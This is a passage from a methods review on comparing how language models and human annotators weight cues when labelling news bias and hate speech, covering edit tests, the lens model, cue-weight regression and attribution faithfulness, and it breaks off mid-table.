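A researcher might ask the model about the cue directly instead of editing the text. This assumes that if the model can identify a phrase as a quotation, it also takes that into account when it judges bias. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on a different kind of judgement, deciding which of two conflicting reports to believe.

In their main comparison, one source's earlier reports had proved correct seven times out of eight and the other's four times out of eight. Zhang and colleagues asked 13 language models which source had the better record. In a separate request, they asked which report to accept. They then exchanged the two records, kept everything else the same and asked again. If the second source supports answer B, then

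swap effect = share choosing B when its source has the better record − share choosing B when its source has the worse record

| Model | Identifies the better record | Swap effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All five models could identify the better source almost every time. GPT-6 Sol always accepted that source's report, but swapping the records didn't change Qwen3.8-27B's choices. The models that ignored the records responded more to other cues, such as when an event happened or whether the reports came from independent evidence. This wasn't necessarily bad reasoning, because the scenarios had no single correct answer.

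The influence of a cue also depended on the prompt. In the older Qwen3.5-27B, the swap effect was 1.0 point with the original text. It rose to 25.6 points when the researchers restated the relevant facts, and to 64.4 when they organised those facts by source and added a rule for weighing evidence. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to the records under any of these conditions. Because a cue's influence depends on both the model and the prompt, researchers should make their edits with the prompt they intend to use for labelling.

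Wang and Song's results seem to show the same split in hate speech detection. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quote hate speech in order to condemn it. The reasons it gave mentioned the quotation but still treated the quoted words as evidence of hate. If those reasons are accurate, the model detected the cue but gave it less weight than HateCheck's annotators did. These errors were spread evenly across groups, so a test that only swapped identity terms would have missed them.

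### What a changed label shows

If an edit changes the model's label, the output for that text depends on something in the edit, but the change doesn't show which part mattered. Replacing "women" with "Muslims" changes the group, but it also changes the word's length, its frequency, and the sentences it usually appears in. Researchers can use several terms for each group and check whether the result holds for most of them.

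Swaps can also subtly change the meaning of a sentence. One HateCheck template is a threat to murder "that woman" in one version and "that trans person" in another. English speakers commonly say "that woman" to pick out an individual, without suggesting that her sex is the reason for the threat, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. GLM treated the first as hyperbole about an individual and the second as hate speech, and a person could see some difference too. This difference in meaning can't explain all the misses about women, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about a group.

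Changing a source label can also change the meaning. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how far models agreed with statements attributed to "a person", "a person from China" or "a person from the USA". *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a case where a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% without an attribution to 0% with the Chinese one. The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to follow their government's position. The drop may reflect the mismatch between speaker and claim rather than a general tendency to disagree with statements attributed to Chinese people. The agreement rates alone can't show which explanation is right, but attributing other claims to the same speaker could.

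Edits that should reverse a label can fail to do so. Wang and Song also tested the four models on film reviews that crowdworkers had minimally edited to turn a negative opinion positive or a positive one negative. All four models got 6.8% of the negative-to-positive edits wrong, compared with 1.4% to 3.4% of the other texts. The models gave sarcasm or leftover negativity as reasons, so some of these apparent errors may be reviews whose meaning the edit didn't fully reverse.

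Edited texts can also be unlike any text a model is given in use. HateCheck's cases average about nine words. Annotators marked only 23 of its original 3,901 cases as unrealistic, and no case was marked by more than one annotator, but a sentence can be realistic without being typical of what people post. One way to check is to compare synthetic texts with real ones, as *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) did with 700 synthetic post texts and 24,783 tweets.

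Results for one model don't carry over to others either. *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes how Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes tested seven systems on 1.3 million sentences, which they generated by combining 125 groups with hateful phrases and the words "all" or "some". The systems didn't judge the sentences consistently.

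An unchanged label is harder to interpret than a changed one. For example, a model might answer "biased" if a sentence has loaded wording or names the Harbour Ledger. If a sentence has both cues, removing only one leaves the label unchanged, even though the model responds to each.

| | Names the Ledger | Doesn't name the Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded wording | Biased | Biased |
| Neutral wording | Biased | Unbiased |

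The original sentence about the mayor has both cues, and removing either one leaves the label at "biased". A researcher who made only these two edits might conclude that neither cue matters, though the model uses nothing else. Removing both cues shows that the label depends on them, as does removing the only cue from a sentence that has just one. If the model also gives a probability, removing one cue may change it even when the label stays the same.

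For a similar reason, passing all of HateCheck's tests wouldn't prove that a model judges hate speech as people do. Röttger and colleagues warn that good performance shows only that a model lacks particular weaknesses.

### Asking people to judge the edited texts

An invariance test checks a model against a rule about what should matter. To find out whether the model differs from people, we also need people's judgements of both versions, since people may break the rule too.

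In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) asked 2,622 Germans and Americans to rate how hateful invented social media posts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with posts attacking Conservatives, they rated posts attacking Muslim immigrants 7 points higher on average and posts attacking women 4 points higher. Severity mattered far more, with extreme threats of violence scoring 42 points above moderate calls for discrimination.

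These participants rated attacks on women as slightly less hateful than attacks on Muslim immigrants, and Hy4 and DeepSeek show a gap in the same direction. The comparison is rough because only the insults and threats had the same wording for every group. Still, it suggests the models could be exaggerating a tendency that untrained people share.

HateCheck can't settle this, because Röttger and colleagues removed templates that divided the annotators, and a majority label hides individual lapses. The annotators did judge every version of each template, and most of them called the statements about women hateful, so a model that misses those statements does depart from the majority. The researchers released the annotations for all the original cases, so anyone could calculate the same excess error for individual annotators and compare it with the models'.

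A person who sees both versions of a sentence may notice the swap and try to be consistent. A model can avoid this problem by judging each version in a separate request, with no memory of the other. Nahar and colleagues avoided it by giving each participant only one kind of author label, but researchers who do this have to compare different groups of people. If 50 people judge each version of a sentence and about half call it biased, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between versions is roughly 20 percentage points either way. Detecting a gap of 8 points therefore takes far more people or many sentences.

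Their results also show that a cue can affect how people judge one kind of text but not another. People rated logically sound comments about the same whichever author label they saw, but the label did affect their ratings of fallacious comments. An experiment with only sound comments would have missed that effect.

For reclaimed slurs, the missing cue is often who wrote the post. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), members of the communities concerned judged tweets containing slurs, once assuming that the author belonged to the group and once assuming that they didn't. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's output was generally closer to the judgements that assumed an outside author. Perspective receives only the text, so its false positives on reclaimed slurs may partly reflect missing information about the author rather than a difference in how it scores the words. The human judges also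 agreed little with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.06 and 0.21), so HateCheck's clear-cut examples leave out much of the difficulty.

*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) describes an experiment on loaded words. Conservative readers rated ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal outlet, each shown either in its original form or with emotive and moralising words replaced by a language model. Language models playing conservative readers did the same task and overestimated how effective the edits would be. The ratings were about trust, not bias, but a model that reacts more strongly than people to the same change of wording gives that cue too much weight, even if it reacts in the right direction.

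*Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on hate speech. Davidson varied the slurs, the user's apparent identity and other features of simulated posts, then had models and 1,854 people judge the posts under a hate speech policy. The larger models responded to context much as people did, while the smaller ones more often showed biases tied to particular words or groups. Prompting could increase the models' sensitivity to context but not remove it.

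## Estimating and comparing cue weights

A controlled edit shows whether one cue can change a label. But most texts contain several cues, and two judges who both respond to loaded wording and identity terms may weight them very differently. Policy capturing, a method from psychology, estimates each judge's weights. Researchers code the same cues in many cases, then use regression to find the weights that best predict the judge's decisions. The method works for both people and models because it needs only the cases and the decisions.

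### From labels to weights

For labels with two values, such as biased and unbiased, the usual choice is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + b<sub>k</sub>x<sub>k</sub>

p is the probability that the judge labels a text biased, each x is 1 if a cue is present and 0 if it is absent, and each b from b<sub>1</sub> on is the weight of that cue. If loaded wording has a weight of 2, its presence multiplies the odds of "biased" by e², or about 7.4, when the other cues are unchanged. The constant b<sub>0</sub> reflects how readily the judge calls any text biased.

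Fitting this equation to an annotator and to a model gives two lists of weights, a and b. Researchers can compare them with cosine similarity:

cosine = (a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + … + a<sub>k</sub>b<sub>k</sub>) / (√(a<sub>1</sub>² + … + a<sub>k</sub>²) × √(b<sub>1</sub>² + … + b<sub>k</sub>²))

The cosine is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Weights of (2, 1) and (4, 2) have a cosine of 1. The calculation leaves out the constant, so a model can flag far more texts than a person does and still have a cosine of 1.

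### The lens model

Cosine similarity compares only the weights. To see how weights produce agreement, psychologists use the lens model. Egon Brunswik developed it in his research on perception, using an analogy by Fritz Heider. People usually can't observe what they are judging directly, so they infer it from cues, which act like a lens. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, describe an early application from 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their answers to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' tested IQ was 0.47.

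In that study, one side of the lens was a psychologist and the other was a test score. Bias has no such independent score, but a person can take one side and a model the other. The lens model equation then splits the agreement between them into parts:

r = G·R<sub>1</sub>·R<sub>2</sub> + C·√(1 − R<sub>1</sub>²)·√(1 − R<sub>2</sub>²)

| Term | What it correlates |
|---|---|
| r | The two judges' judgements |
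| R<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>2</sub> | Each judge's judgements with the predictions from that judge's own weights |
| G | The two sets of predictions |
| C | The two sets of residuals, which are the parts of the judgements that the weights don't predict |

The first product is the agreement that comes from the coded cues, and the second is the agreement from anything else. R is high when a judge applies the same weights from case to case. It can be low because the judge is erratic or because the judge consistently follows a rule that a weighted sum can't express.

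Suppose a person and a model have identical weights, so G is 1, but each applies them inconsistently, so R is 0.7 for both. If C is 0, their agreement is only 1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) averaged these terms over 259 judgement tasks from five decades of research. People's judgements correlated with the true outcomes at 0.55 on average, with G at 0.81, R at about 0.80 for both the judgements and the outcomes, and C at 0.05. Bias models need not match these averages, because the people were predicting outcomes rather than another judge's judgements. But the results suggest that inconsistency alone can lower agreement a good deal.

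The equation assumes linear regression. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* (Yang, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) uses a version for yes-or-no judgements. This version has two more terms because, with logistic regression, one judge's predictions can correlate with the other's residuals.

### When cues go together

Suppose half the sentences in a set contain loaded wording, half name a newspaper, the Harbour Ledger, and the two cues are both present or both absent in 95% of the sentences. The correlation between the cues is then 0.9. An annotator rates the sentences for bias only by their wording, and a model rates them only by whether they name the newspaper.

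With wording listed first, the annotator's weights are (1, 0) and the model's are (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. But the annotator's predicted ratings depend only on the wording and the model's only on the newspaper, and these two cues correlate at 0.9, so G is also 0.9. If both values of R are 0.85 and C is 0, agreement is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.65. With the same R and C, two judges who both used only the wording would have an agreement of 0.72, just 0.07 higher.

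A high G therefore shows that two judges' weights lead to similar predictions on these particular texts, not that the judges share weights. If the cues are uncorrelated and researchers rescale them to have the same spread, G equals the cosine, which is another reason to include plenty of conflict items.

The same correlation makes the weights hard to estimate, because researchers can tell which cue a judge is using only from the 5% of sentences where the cues diverge. The standard errors of the weights are larger than with uncorrelated cues by a factor of 1 / √(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3, so researchers need about five times as many sentences for the same precision. Yang and colleagues had this problem when they fitted weights for five cues, such as heart rate and blood pressure, to nurses' judgements of 20 patients. Several cues were closely correlated, and many standard errors were so large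 that the researchers dropped one cue, the patient's level of consciousness.

A common remedy is ridge regression, which penalises large weights. This makes the estimates more stable, but it also spreads weight across correlated cues. In the Ledger example, a penalty equal to a tenth of each cue's variance would raise the estimated cosine from 0 to about 0.57, although the two judges have no cue in common.

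### Ten models and a human rights court

*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) compared language models' cue weights with those of a court and a bank. The court's and bank's decisions are not bias labels, but the study measured both agreement and similarity of weights for the same models.

The court cases were 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on Article 6, the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case for 45 yes-or-no features about matters such as delay, legal counsel and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten language models then decided the cases from structured profiles. Weller and Barkett fitted one ridge logistic regression to the court's decisions and a separate one to each model's decisions, then calculated the cosine between the court's weights and each model's.

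The cosines ranged from −0.211 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.844 for GPT-5.4-mini. Six models scored 0.59 or above, and the other four were near zero or negative. A model's price and its scores on general benchmarks did not predict its cosine.

In a second condition, the models also received the court's weights as lists of strong, moderate and weak indicators. This raised the cosine by 0.906 for GPT-5.4-nano and by 0.682 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a third condition, each model received the differences between its own weights and the court's and had to correct for them. The cosine for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose by about as much as before, but the cosine for Grok 4.1 Fast, which had started at 0.842, fell by 0.346.

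Across ten models and three conditions, the cosine correlated with accuracy at 0.85. Models that agreed with the court more often usually also weighted the features more like the court did. This is good evidence that agreement can sometimes indicate shared weights. The lens model also predicts this result when features aren't closely correlated, because different weights then produce different decisions.

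The 30 data points behind this result come from only ten models, so they are not independent. The court's fitted weights also predict its decisions only moderately well. Given one random case with a violation and one without, they rank the case with the violation higher about 71% of the time (an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.714). Much of what influenced the court's decisions must lie outside the 45 features or in how they combine, and the cosine doesn't measure that part.

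GPT-5.4-mini coded the features and also had the highest cosine. If it misread a case the same way when coding and when deciding, its decisions would fit the codes better than another model's would. Such shared errors can't explain the high scores in general, because Grok 4.1 Fast comes from another developer and scored almost the same.

### Five models and a bank

The credit cases came from a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants rated as good or bad risks. Weller and Barkett treat these ratings as a bank's past decisions. The data already contained 20 cues, such as the length of the loan and the applicant's employment. The results below are for 600 cases, half of them rated good.

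| Model | Cosine with the bank | Accuracy | Applicants rated good | AUC of the model's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.057 | 53.5% | 9.2% | 0.907 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.025 | 52.5% | 5.5% | 0.930 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.033 | 48.3% | 68.0% | 0.930 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.043 | 48.8% | 37.5% | 0.939 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.246 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 0.944 |

A regression on the bank's own decisions was right 71.5% of the time, while the models were close to chance. Each model's decisions were still easy to predict from the cues, as the last column shows, so the models weren't answering at random. In lens model terms, R was high and G was low, meaning the models had consistent policies that differed from the bank's.

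Accuracy and the cosine both miss how differently the models treated applicants. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68%, but their accuracies differ by about four points and both cosines are near zero. The difference in how often they gave good ratings would appear in the constant b<sub>0</sub>, which the cosine leaves out.

Across all conditions, the cosine correlated with accuracy at 0.77, but this fell to 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano. The models in the table fall almost in order, but with 600 cases, each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so the order of the middle models could easily be chance. None of the models in the credit results agreed well with the bank, so these results can't show whether agreement tracks shared weights among models that do.

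The regressions also showed that the bank's policy gave weight to attributes that anti-discrimination law now protects. A cue's relative weight is its share of the judge's total weight. For the bank, this was 0.16 for personal status and sex and 0.13 for being a foreign worker, about as much as for employment (0.17) or housing (0.16). The models averaged 0.08 and 0.11 on these two protected cues. A model with a cosine of 1 would have reproduced the bank's use of sex and nationality, so whether to copy a human policy has to be decided separately from measuring how closely a model matches it.

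When the models received the bank's weights, their average weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and on the length of the loan from 0.06 to 0.18. Their weight on personal status and sex stayed almost the same, and four of the five models gave less weight to foreign-worker status. Weller and Barkett read this as resistance to discriminatory cues. They acknowledge that the models may instead be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy, and that separating the two explanations would require testing whether the resistance is limited to protected attributes. Employment and housing would make a good comparison, since the bank weighted them about as heavily as the protected attributes.

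### Agreement can rise while weights diverge

Raising agreement doesn't always bring the weights closer. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models choose the better of two answers to a query and compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. They fitted one set of weights to each model's choices and another to reference labels, which came from people, other models or benchmarks. They then gave four of the models a rubric listing the six attributes with the largest reference weights. For the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, agreement with the reference labels rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, but the cosine between its weights and the reference weights fell from 0.59 to 0.54. Both measures rose for the other three models. These findings are consistent with the court result being a tendency with exceptions.

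The study also separates detecting a cue from giving it weight. When two models preferred different answers, they still agreed on which answer had more of a given attribute in 85.9% of comparisons. Even when Cao and colleagues fitted every model's weights to the same attribute codes, the weights of two models correlated at only 0.575 on average. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how the models weighted attributes rather than how they detected them, although they agreed much less on which answer had more of some important attributes, such as factual accuracy.

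### The weights people say they use

Asking annotators how important each cue is to them would be much cheaper than estimating the weights from their judgments. Researchers have often compared the two kinds of weights. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, they typically correlate between 0.40 and 0.70. People therefore know something about their own weights, but their reports aren't accurate enough to replace the estimates.

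Some of the gap may come from how researchers fitted the weights. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) criticises older studies for assuming that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Only 40% of its participants did so, and the others used simpler rules, such as going by a single attribute.

Their participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also inferred weights from each person's choices, using the decision rule that fitted that person best. The reported and inferred weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films. Participants reported their weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices could estimate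 them, so they were probably not just inferring the weights from their own behaviour. But participants were shown the attributes, whereas an annotator has to find the cues in a text and may not notice which ones affected their judgement.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied judgements of ordinary text using a dataset of 29,347 AI responses rated by 1,396 people. Before rating the responses, these people completed a survey on how important seven qualities of AI responses were to them, such as being factual or helpful. The survey did not cover length, but among responses to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale.

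The researchers also chose a measurable text feature to stand for each quality. People who said a quality was relatively important to them did not, on average, give detectably more weight to the matching feature, but they did give higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on that quality. The mismatch may therefore arise partly because the features measure the qualities poorly. For example, the researchers measured factuality by counting a response's numbers and capitalised words, which is probably not what people mean by the term. Similarly, an annotator who claims to judge bias by tone could be right even if a count of loaded words does not predict their labels.

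More concrete statements were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers in written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had asked in an earlier conversation. Researchers may therefore learn more about annotators' weights by asking about specific cues, such as whether a quotation makes a difference, than by asking about fairness or tone.

Language models' reports are also only partly reliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or software products described by four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A regression fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted 80.4% of its new ones, but the model named the most influential attribute in the regression only 61.0% of the time.

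Near ties between attributes explain some of these mismatches. Freedman and Toni tested which account was better by removing one attribute at a time in 314 cases where the two differed. Removing the regression's attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The captured weights were therefore the better guide to what affected the choice, though far from perfect.

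The credit study contains a similar mismatch. Claude Haiku 4.5 described foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but that cue's captured relative weight was 0.15 at first and 0.03 after the model received the bank's policy.

### Applying the method to bias labels

To estimate cue weights for bias labels, researchers would first list the cues that the guidelines mention, such as loaded wording and slanted detail, and possible shortcuts, such as the outlet, identity terms and topic. People would code each sentence for these cues without seeing any labels. Several annotators and the model would then label the same sentences, and the researchers would fit a separate regression to the labels from each annotator and from the model. The sample should include many sentences whose cues conflict, even if these are rare in ordinary news.

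Each judge has to label many sentences. Yes-or-no labels with correlated cues require more than the five to ten cases per cue in the rule of thumb that Yang and colleagues cite, which is for linear regression. With 400 sentences and rescaled cues, the standard error of a logistic weight is at least 0.10, or at least 0.23 if the cue correlates at 0.9 with another.

A few dozen labels per crowdworker are too few to estimate each person's weights. In the study of AI responses, people had a median of six conversations, and weights estimated from two halves of the same person's conversations correlated at only 0.02 on average, even though people did differ in stable ways. Researchers could instead pool the annotators' labels to estimate average weights for the group, but these, like a majority rationale, might not match any one person's.

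As with highlighted words, researchers should compare the model's similarity to the annotators with the annotators' similarity to one another. Here, similarity is the cosine between two judges' weights. Researchers should also report R for each judge. A low R means that the weights leave much of that judge's labelling unexplained, which makes the cosine less informative.

If researchers invented the texts, they could vary each cue independently, so the cues would no longer be correlated. Experiments such as Davidson's study of hate speech already do this by varying several features of simulated posts at once. But judges may behave differently with artificial material. Yang and colleagues had 97 nurses assess the same patients from written descriptions and from a computerised mannequin. The nurses' judgements matched the real outcomes less well with the mannequin, and G was lower.

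### What fitted weights can miss

The regression can't give a weight to a cue that nobody coded. If a person and a model both respond to uncoded sarcasm, the shared influence will show up in C or in the weight of a coded cue that often accompanies sarcasm. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.13 when judges had to work out the cues for themselves, compared with 0.03 when researchers supplied them. Annotators reading news sentences also have to work out the cues for themselves, so a study of bias labels should report C and not assume it is zero.

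A weighted sum also can't represent a cue whose effect depends on another cue. Loaded wording, for example, may count as bias in the outlet's own voice but not inside a quotation. The regression can express this only if it includes an extra term for sentences that have both loaded wording and a quotation, and covering every pair of five cues would take ten such terms. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which linear models fitted human judgements well and more complex patterns added little. That may be less true of hate speech, where a group's name and an insult can each be harmless until the insult is aimed at the group.

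A regression that predicts someone's judgements well may not describe how they reach them. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* criticises regression-based lens models for concentrating on the outcome of judgement at the expense of the process. Two judges with the same weights might combine the cues in a different order or stop at different points. This matters less for reasoning alignment than for psychology, because reasoning alignment concerns which cues affect the labels and by how much.

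Coding ten cues in each of hundreds of sentences takes thousands of decisions, so researchers may want to use a language model. If the model under test does the coding, its misreadings can affect both the cues and the labels, and its weights will look more orderly than they are. Researchers can instead use a different model and have people check a sample, especially the conflict items, where a few coding errors could change the estimated weights considerably.

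A low weight also doesn't show whether the judge missed the cue or noticed it and discounted it. When the judge is a person, researchers have to infer this from judgements and reports. When it is a language model, they can also look inside it. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies the lens model to language models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It divides the language model's side into two lenses, one for how its internal representation encodes the cues and one for how it turns that representation into an answer.

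## Comparing the words a model relies on with the words people highlight

Attributions score every word in a text, whereas fitted weights cover only the cues that researchers coded. Researchers can check whether the highest-scoring words are those that annotators highlighted. They also need to test whether the attributions faithfully reflect what the model relies on, because otherwise a match is not evidence of shared cues.

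### How attribution methods score words

BERT and similar classifiers process a text in layers. In each layer, every word's representation takes in information from the other words, and attention weights determine how much comes from each. The classifier adds a marker at the start of the text and bases its label on the marker's representation in the last layer. The simplest attribution is the attention weight from that marker to each word.

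By the last layer, however, each word's representation contains information from its neighbours. Attention rollout therefore combines the weights from all the layers. In each layer, it averages the attention heads, which are sets of weights that operate in parallel, and gives half the weight to each word's own representation. It then multiplies the resulting matrices together.

A word can also receive a large attention weight that hardly affects the label. Gradient × attention corrects for this:

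score of word i = a<sub>i</sub> × ∂y/∂a<sub>i</sub>

Here a<sub>i</sub> is the marker's attention weight on word i. The second factor, the gradient, is how quickly the model's output y changes as a<sub>i</sub> changes.

SHAP needs only the model's outputs. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

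The sum covers every subset S of the other words, n is the number of words, and f(S) is the model's output given only the words in S. The score for word i is equal to the average change in the output when word i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the full text and a baseline output without the words. A six-word headline has 720 orders, and longer texts have so many that software has to estimate the average.

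### Scoring the match

Suppose people highlight "finally" and "admits" in the headline "Mayor finally admits delay, Ledger reports." A model gives the label "biased" a probability of 0.30 when all the words are hidden, and each word revealed adds a fixed amount to that probability.

| | Mayor | finally | admits | delay | Ledger | reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People highlight it | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
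| Amount added | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

The full headline gets a probability of 0.90. Since no word's effect depends on the others, the amounts added are also the SHAP scores.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual ways to compare such scores with human highlights. One is to take as many top-scoring words as people typically highlight, which here gives "Ledger" and "admits". People also highlighted one of these two words, so precision, recall and token F1 are all 0.50. The two sets contain three different words and share one, so their overlap, or intersection over union, is 1/3. A stricter score counts a text as a match only if this overlap exceeds 0.5, so the headline would not count.

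AUROC is the AUC from the study of court decisions, applied here to words, and it doesn't need a cut-off. It is the probability that a random highlighted word scores higher than a random unmarked one, so chance is 0.5. The headline has two highlighted words and four unmarked ones, which make 8 pairs. "Ledger" scores higher than both highlighted words, and the other three unmarked words score lower than both, so AUROC is 6/8 = 0.75. This is well above chance, even though the model gives the newspaper's name twice as much weight as the two loaded words together. AUROC uses only the ranking, so it would be the same if "Ledger" added 0.16.

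### Testing the scores by deleting words

DeYoung and colleagues also proposed two tests of faithfulness. If p is the model's probability for the label it originally chose, then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the selected words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(selected words alone)

A faithful selection of words should have a high comprehensiveness score, because the model's prediction depends on those words, and a sufficiency score near zero, because those words alone are enough to produce it.

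| Selected words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "Ledger", "admits" (the model's top two) | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
| "finally", "admits" (people's highlights) | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |

The attributions describe this model well and show that it relies mainly on a word people ignored. An explanation that cited "finally" and "admits" would be plausible but unfaithful. Deleting the words people highlighted, as in the second row, directly tests whether the model depends on them, without using attributions.

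An attribution method can score well on faithfulness to the model and poorly on agreement with people, or the reverse. DeYoung and colleagues trained one model on each of seven datasets and applied several attribution methods to it. On all seven, the words selected by LIME, which estimates each word's effect from altered copies of the text, had higher comprehensiveness than those selected by attention. But on five of them, attention ranked the words people had highlighted higher than LIME did, so choosing between the two methods by their match to people would usually have meant choosing the less faithful one.

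### Models with equal accuracy and different matches

On HateXplain, the most accurate of Mathew and colleagues' classifiers matched people's highlights less closely than a less accurate one did. The most accurate was a BERT model trained on both the labels and the highlights. Its accuracy was 69.8%, and its attention had a token F1 of 0.411 against the highlights. A recurrent network, an older design that reads words in sequence, had an accuracy of 62.9% after similar training but a token F1 of 0.506. The results also depend on the attribution method. For the BERT model, the sufficiency of the top five words was 0.160 when attention chose them and 0.004 when LIME did.

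Muscato and colleagues trained two models on HateXplain, and both had an accuracy of 0.704. On the strict score, which requires an overlap above half, one got 0.141 and the other 0.498. Their token F1 scores were much closer, at 0.504 and 0.552, so the cut-off probably exaggerates the difference.

Chen and colleagues made the most detailed comparison for news bias. They trained base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on a balanced set of 2,762 BABE sentences. They trained each model once in the standard way and once with attention supervision, which also rewards attention to the words people highlighted. The last three columns give the AUROC of each attribution method against those highlights.

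| Model and training | Macro F1 | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient × attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, standard | 0.829 | 0.523 | 0.497 | 0.583 |
| BERT base, supervised | 0.805 | 0.476 | 0.506 | 0.566 |
| BERT large, standard | 0.812 | 0.554 | 0.515 | 0.621 |
| BERT large, supervised | 0.809 | 0.487 | 0.496 | 0.535 |
| RoBERTa base, standard | 0.843 | 0.492 | 0.426 | 0.687 |
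| RoBERTa base, supervised | 0.831 | 0.575 | 0.465 | 0.674 |
| RoBERTa large, standard | 0.849 | 0.470 | 0.484 | 0.620 |
| RoBERTa large, supervised | 0.863 | 0.512 | 0.522 | 0.661 |

All the models label sentences well, but attention and rollout are little better than chance, and sometimes worse, at ranking the words people highlighted above the rest. Gradient × attention has the highest AUROC for all eight models, although Chen and colleagues say that no attribution method consistently dominates.

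Even the best result, 0.687, is modest. Highlights cover 6.18% of the tokens (words or parts of words) on average, or about two in a 31-token sentence. With an AUROC of 0.687, about nine of the other 29 tokens would score higher than a typical highlighted one. Some of those nine may be words that only one annotator marked, since BABE required two annotators to mark a word before counting it as highlighted.

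Standard BERT base and supervised RoBERTa base have almost the same macro F1, at 0.829 and 0.831, but their best AUROCs are 0.583 and 0.674. AUROC varies between sentences with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Since the test set has about 207 biased sentences, the AUROC gap is roughly three standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance.

The AUROC for standard RoBERTa base ranges from 0.426 to 0.687 depending on the attribution method, a wider range than the gap between the best scores of any two models. RoBERTa may therefore score higher because gradient × attention suits it better than BERT, rather than because it relies more on the words people rely on. It is safer to conclude that macro F1 doesn't predict how well a model's attributions will match the highlights.

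Other evidence suggests that a model's accuracy and its match with human highlights can rise together. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, trained three language models for ten rounds and compared their attributions with human highlights after each round. On a fact-checking task, the correlation between accuracy and this match across rounds was 0.70 to 0.97. On an inference task with three possible labels, Llama 2 started at 38% accuracy, close to guessing. Training raised its token F1 against the highlights from 0.35 to 0.46, compared with 0.27 for random words.

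These models were mostly learning a task they could not do at first. A model that is guessing is unlikely to rely on the relevant words, so the match should improve as it learns. On a third task, where accuracy was above 80% from the start, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.61. Chen and colleagues compared models that could all do the task already. Even on the fact-checking task, the final match was only two to five percentage points better than for random words.

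### Tracing the effect of highlighted words inside the model

Chen and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that carry the effect of the highlighted words. They used activation patching, which transfers internal values from one run of a model to another. They ran the model on each sentence in its original form and with the highlighted words masked. Then they ran the masked version again, replacing one head's output with its output from the original sentence. A head mattered if replacing its output changed the probability of "biased" a lot.

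They ranked the heads by this effect and tested the top ones as a group, or circuit. The measure was the gap between the average probability of "biased" for biased sentences and for unbiased ones. They calculated it in three conditions:

| Condition | Input | Outputs of the circuit's heads |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Original | Original |
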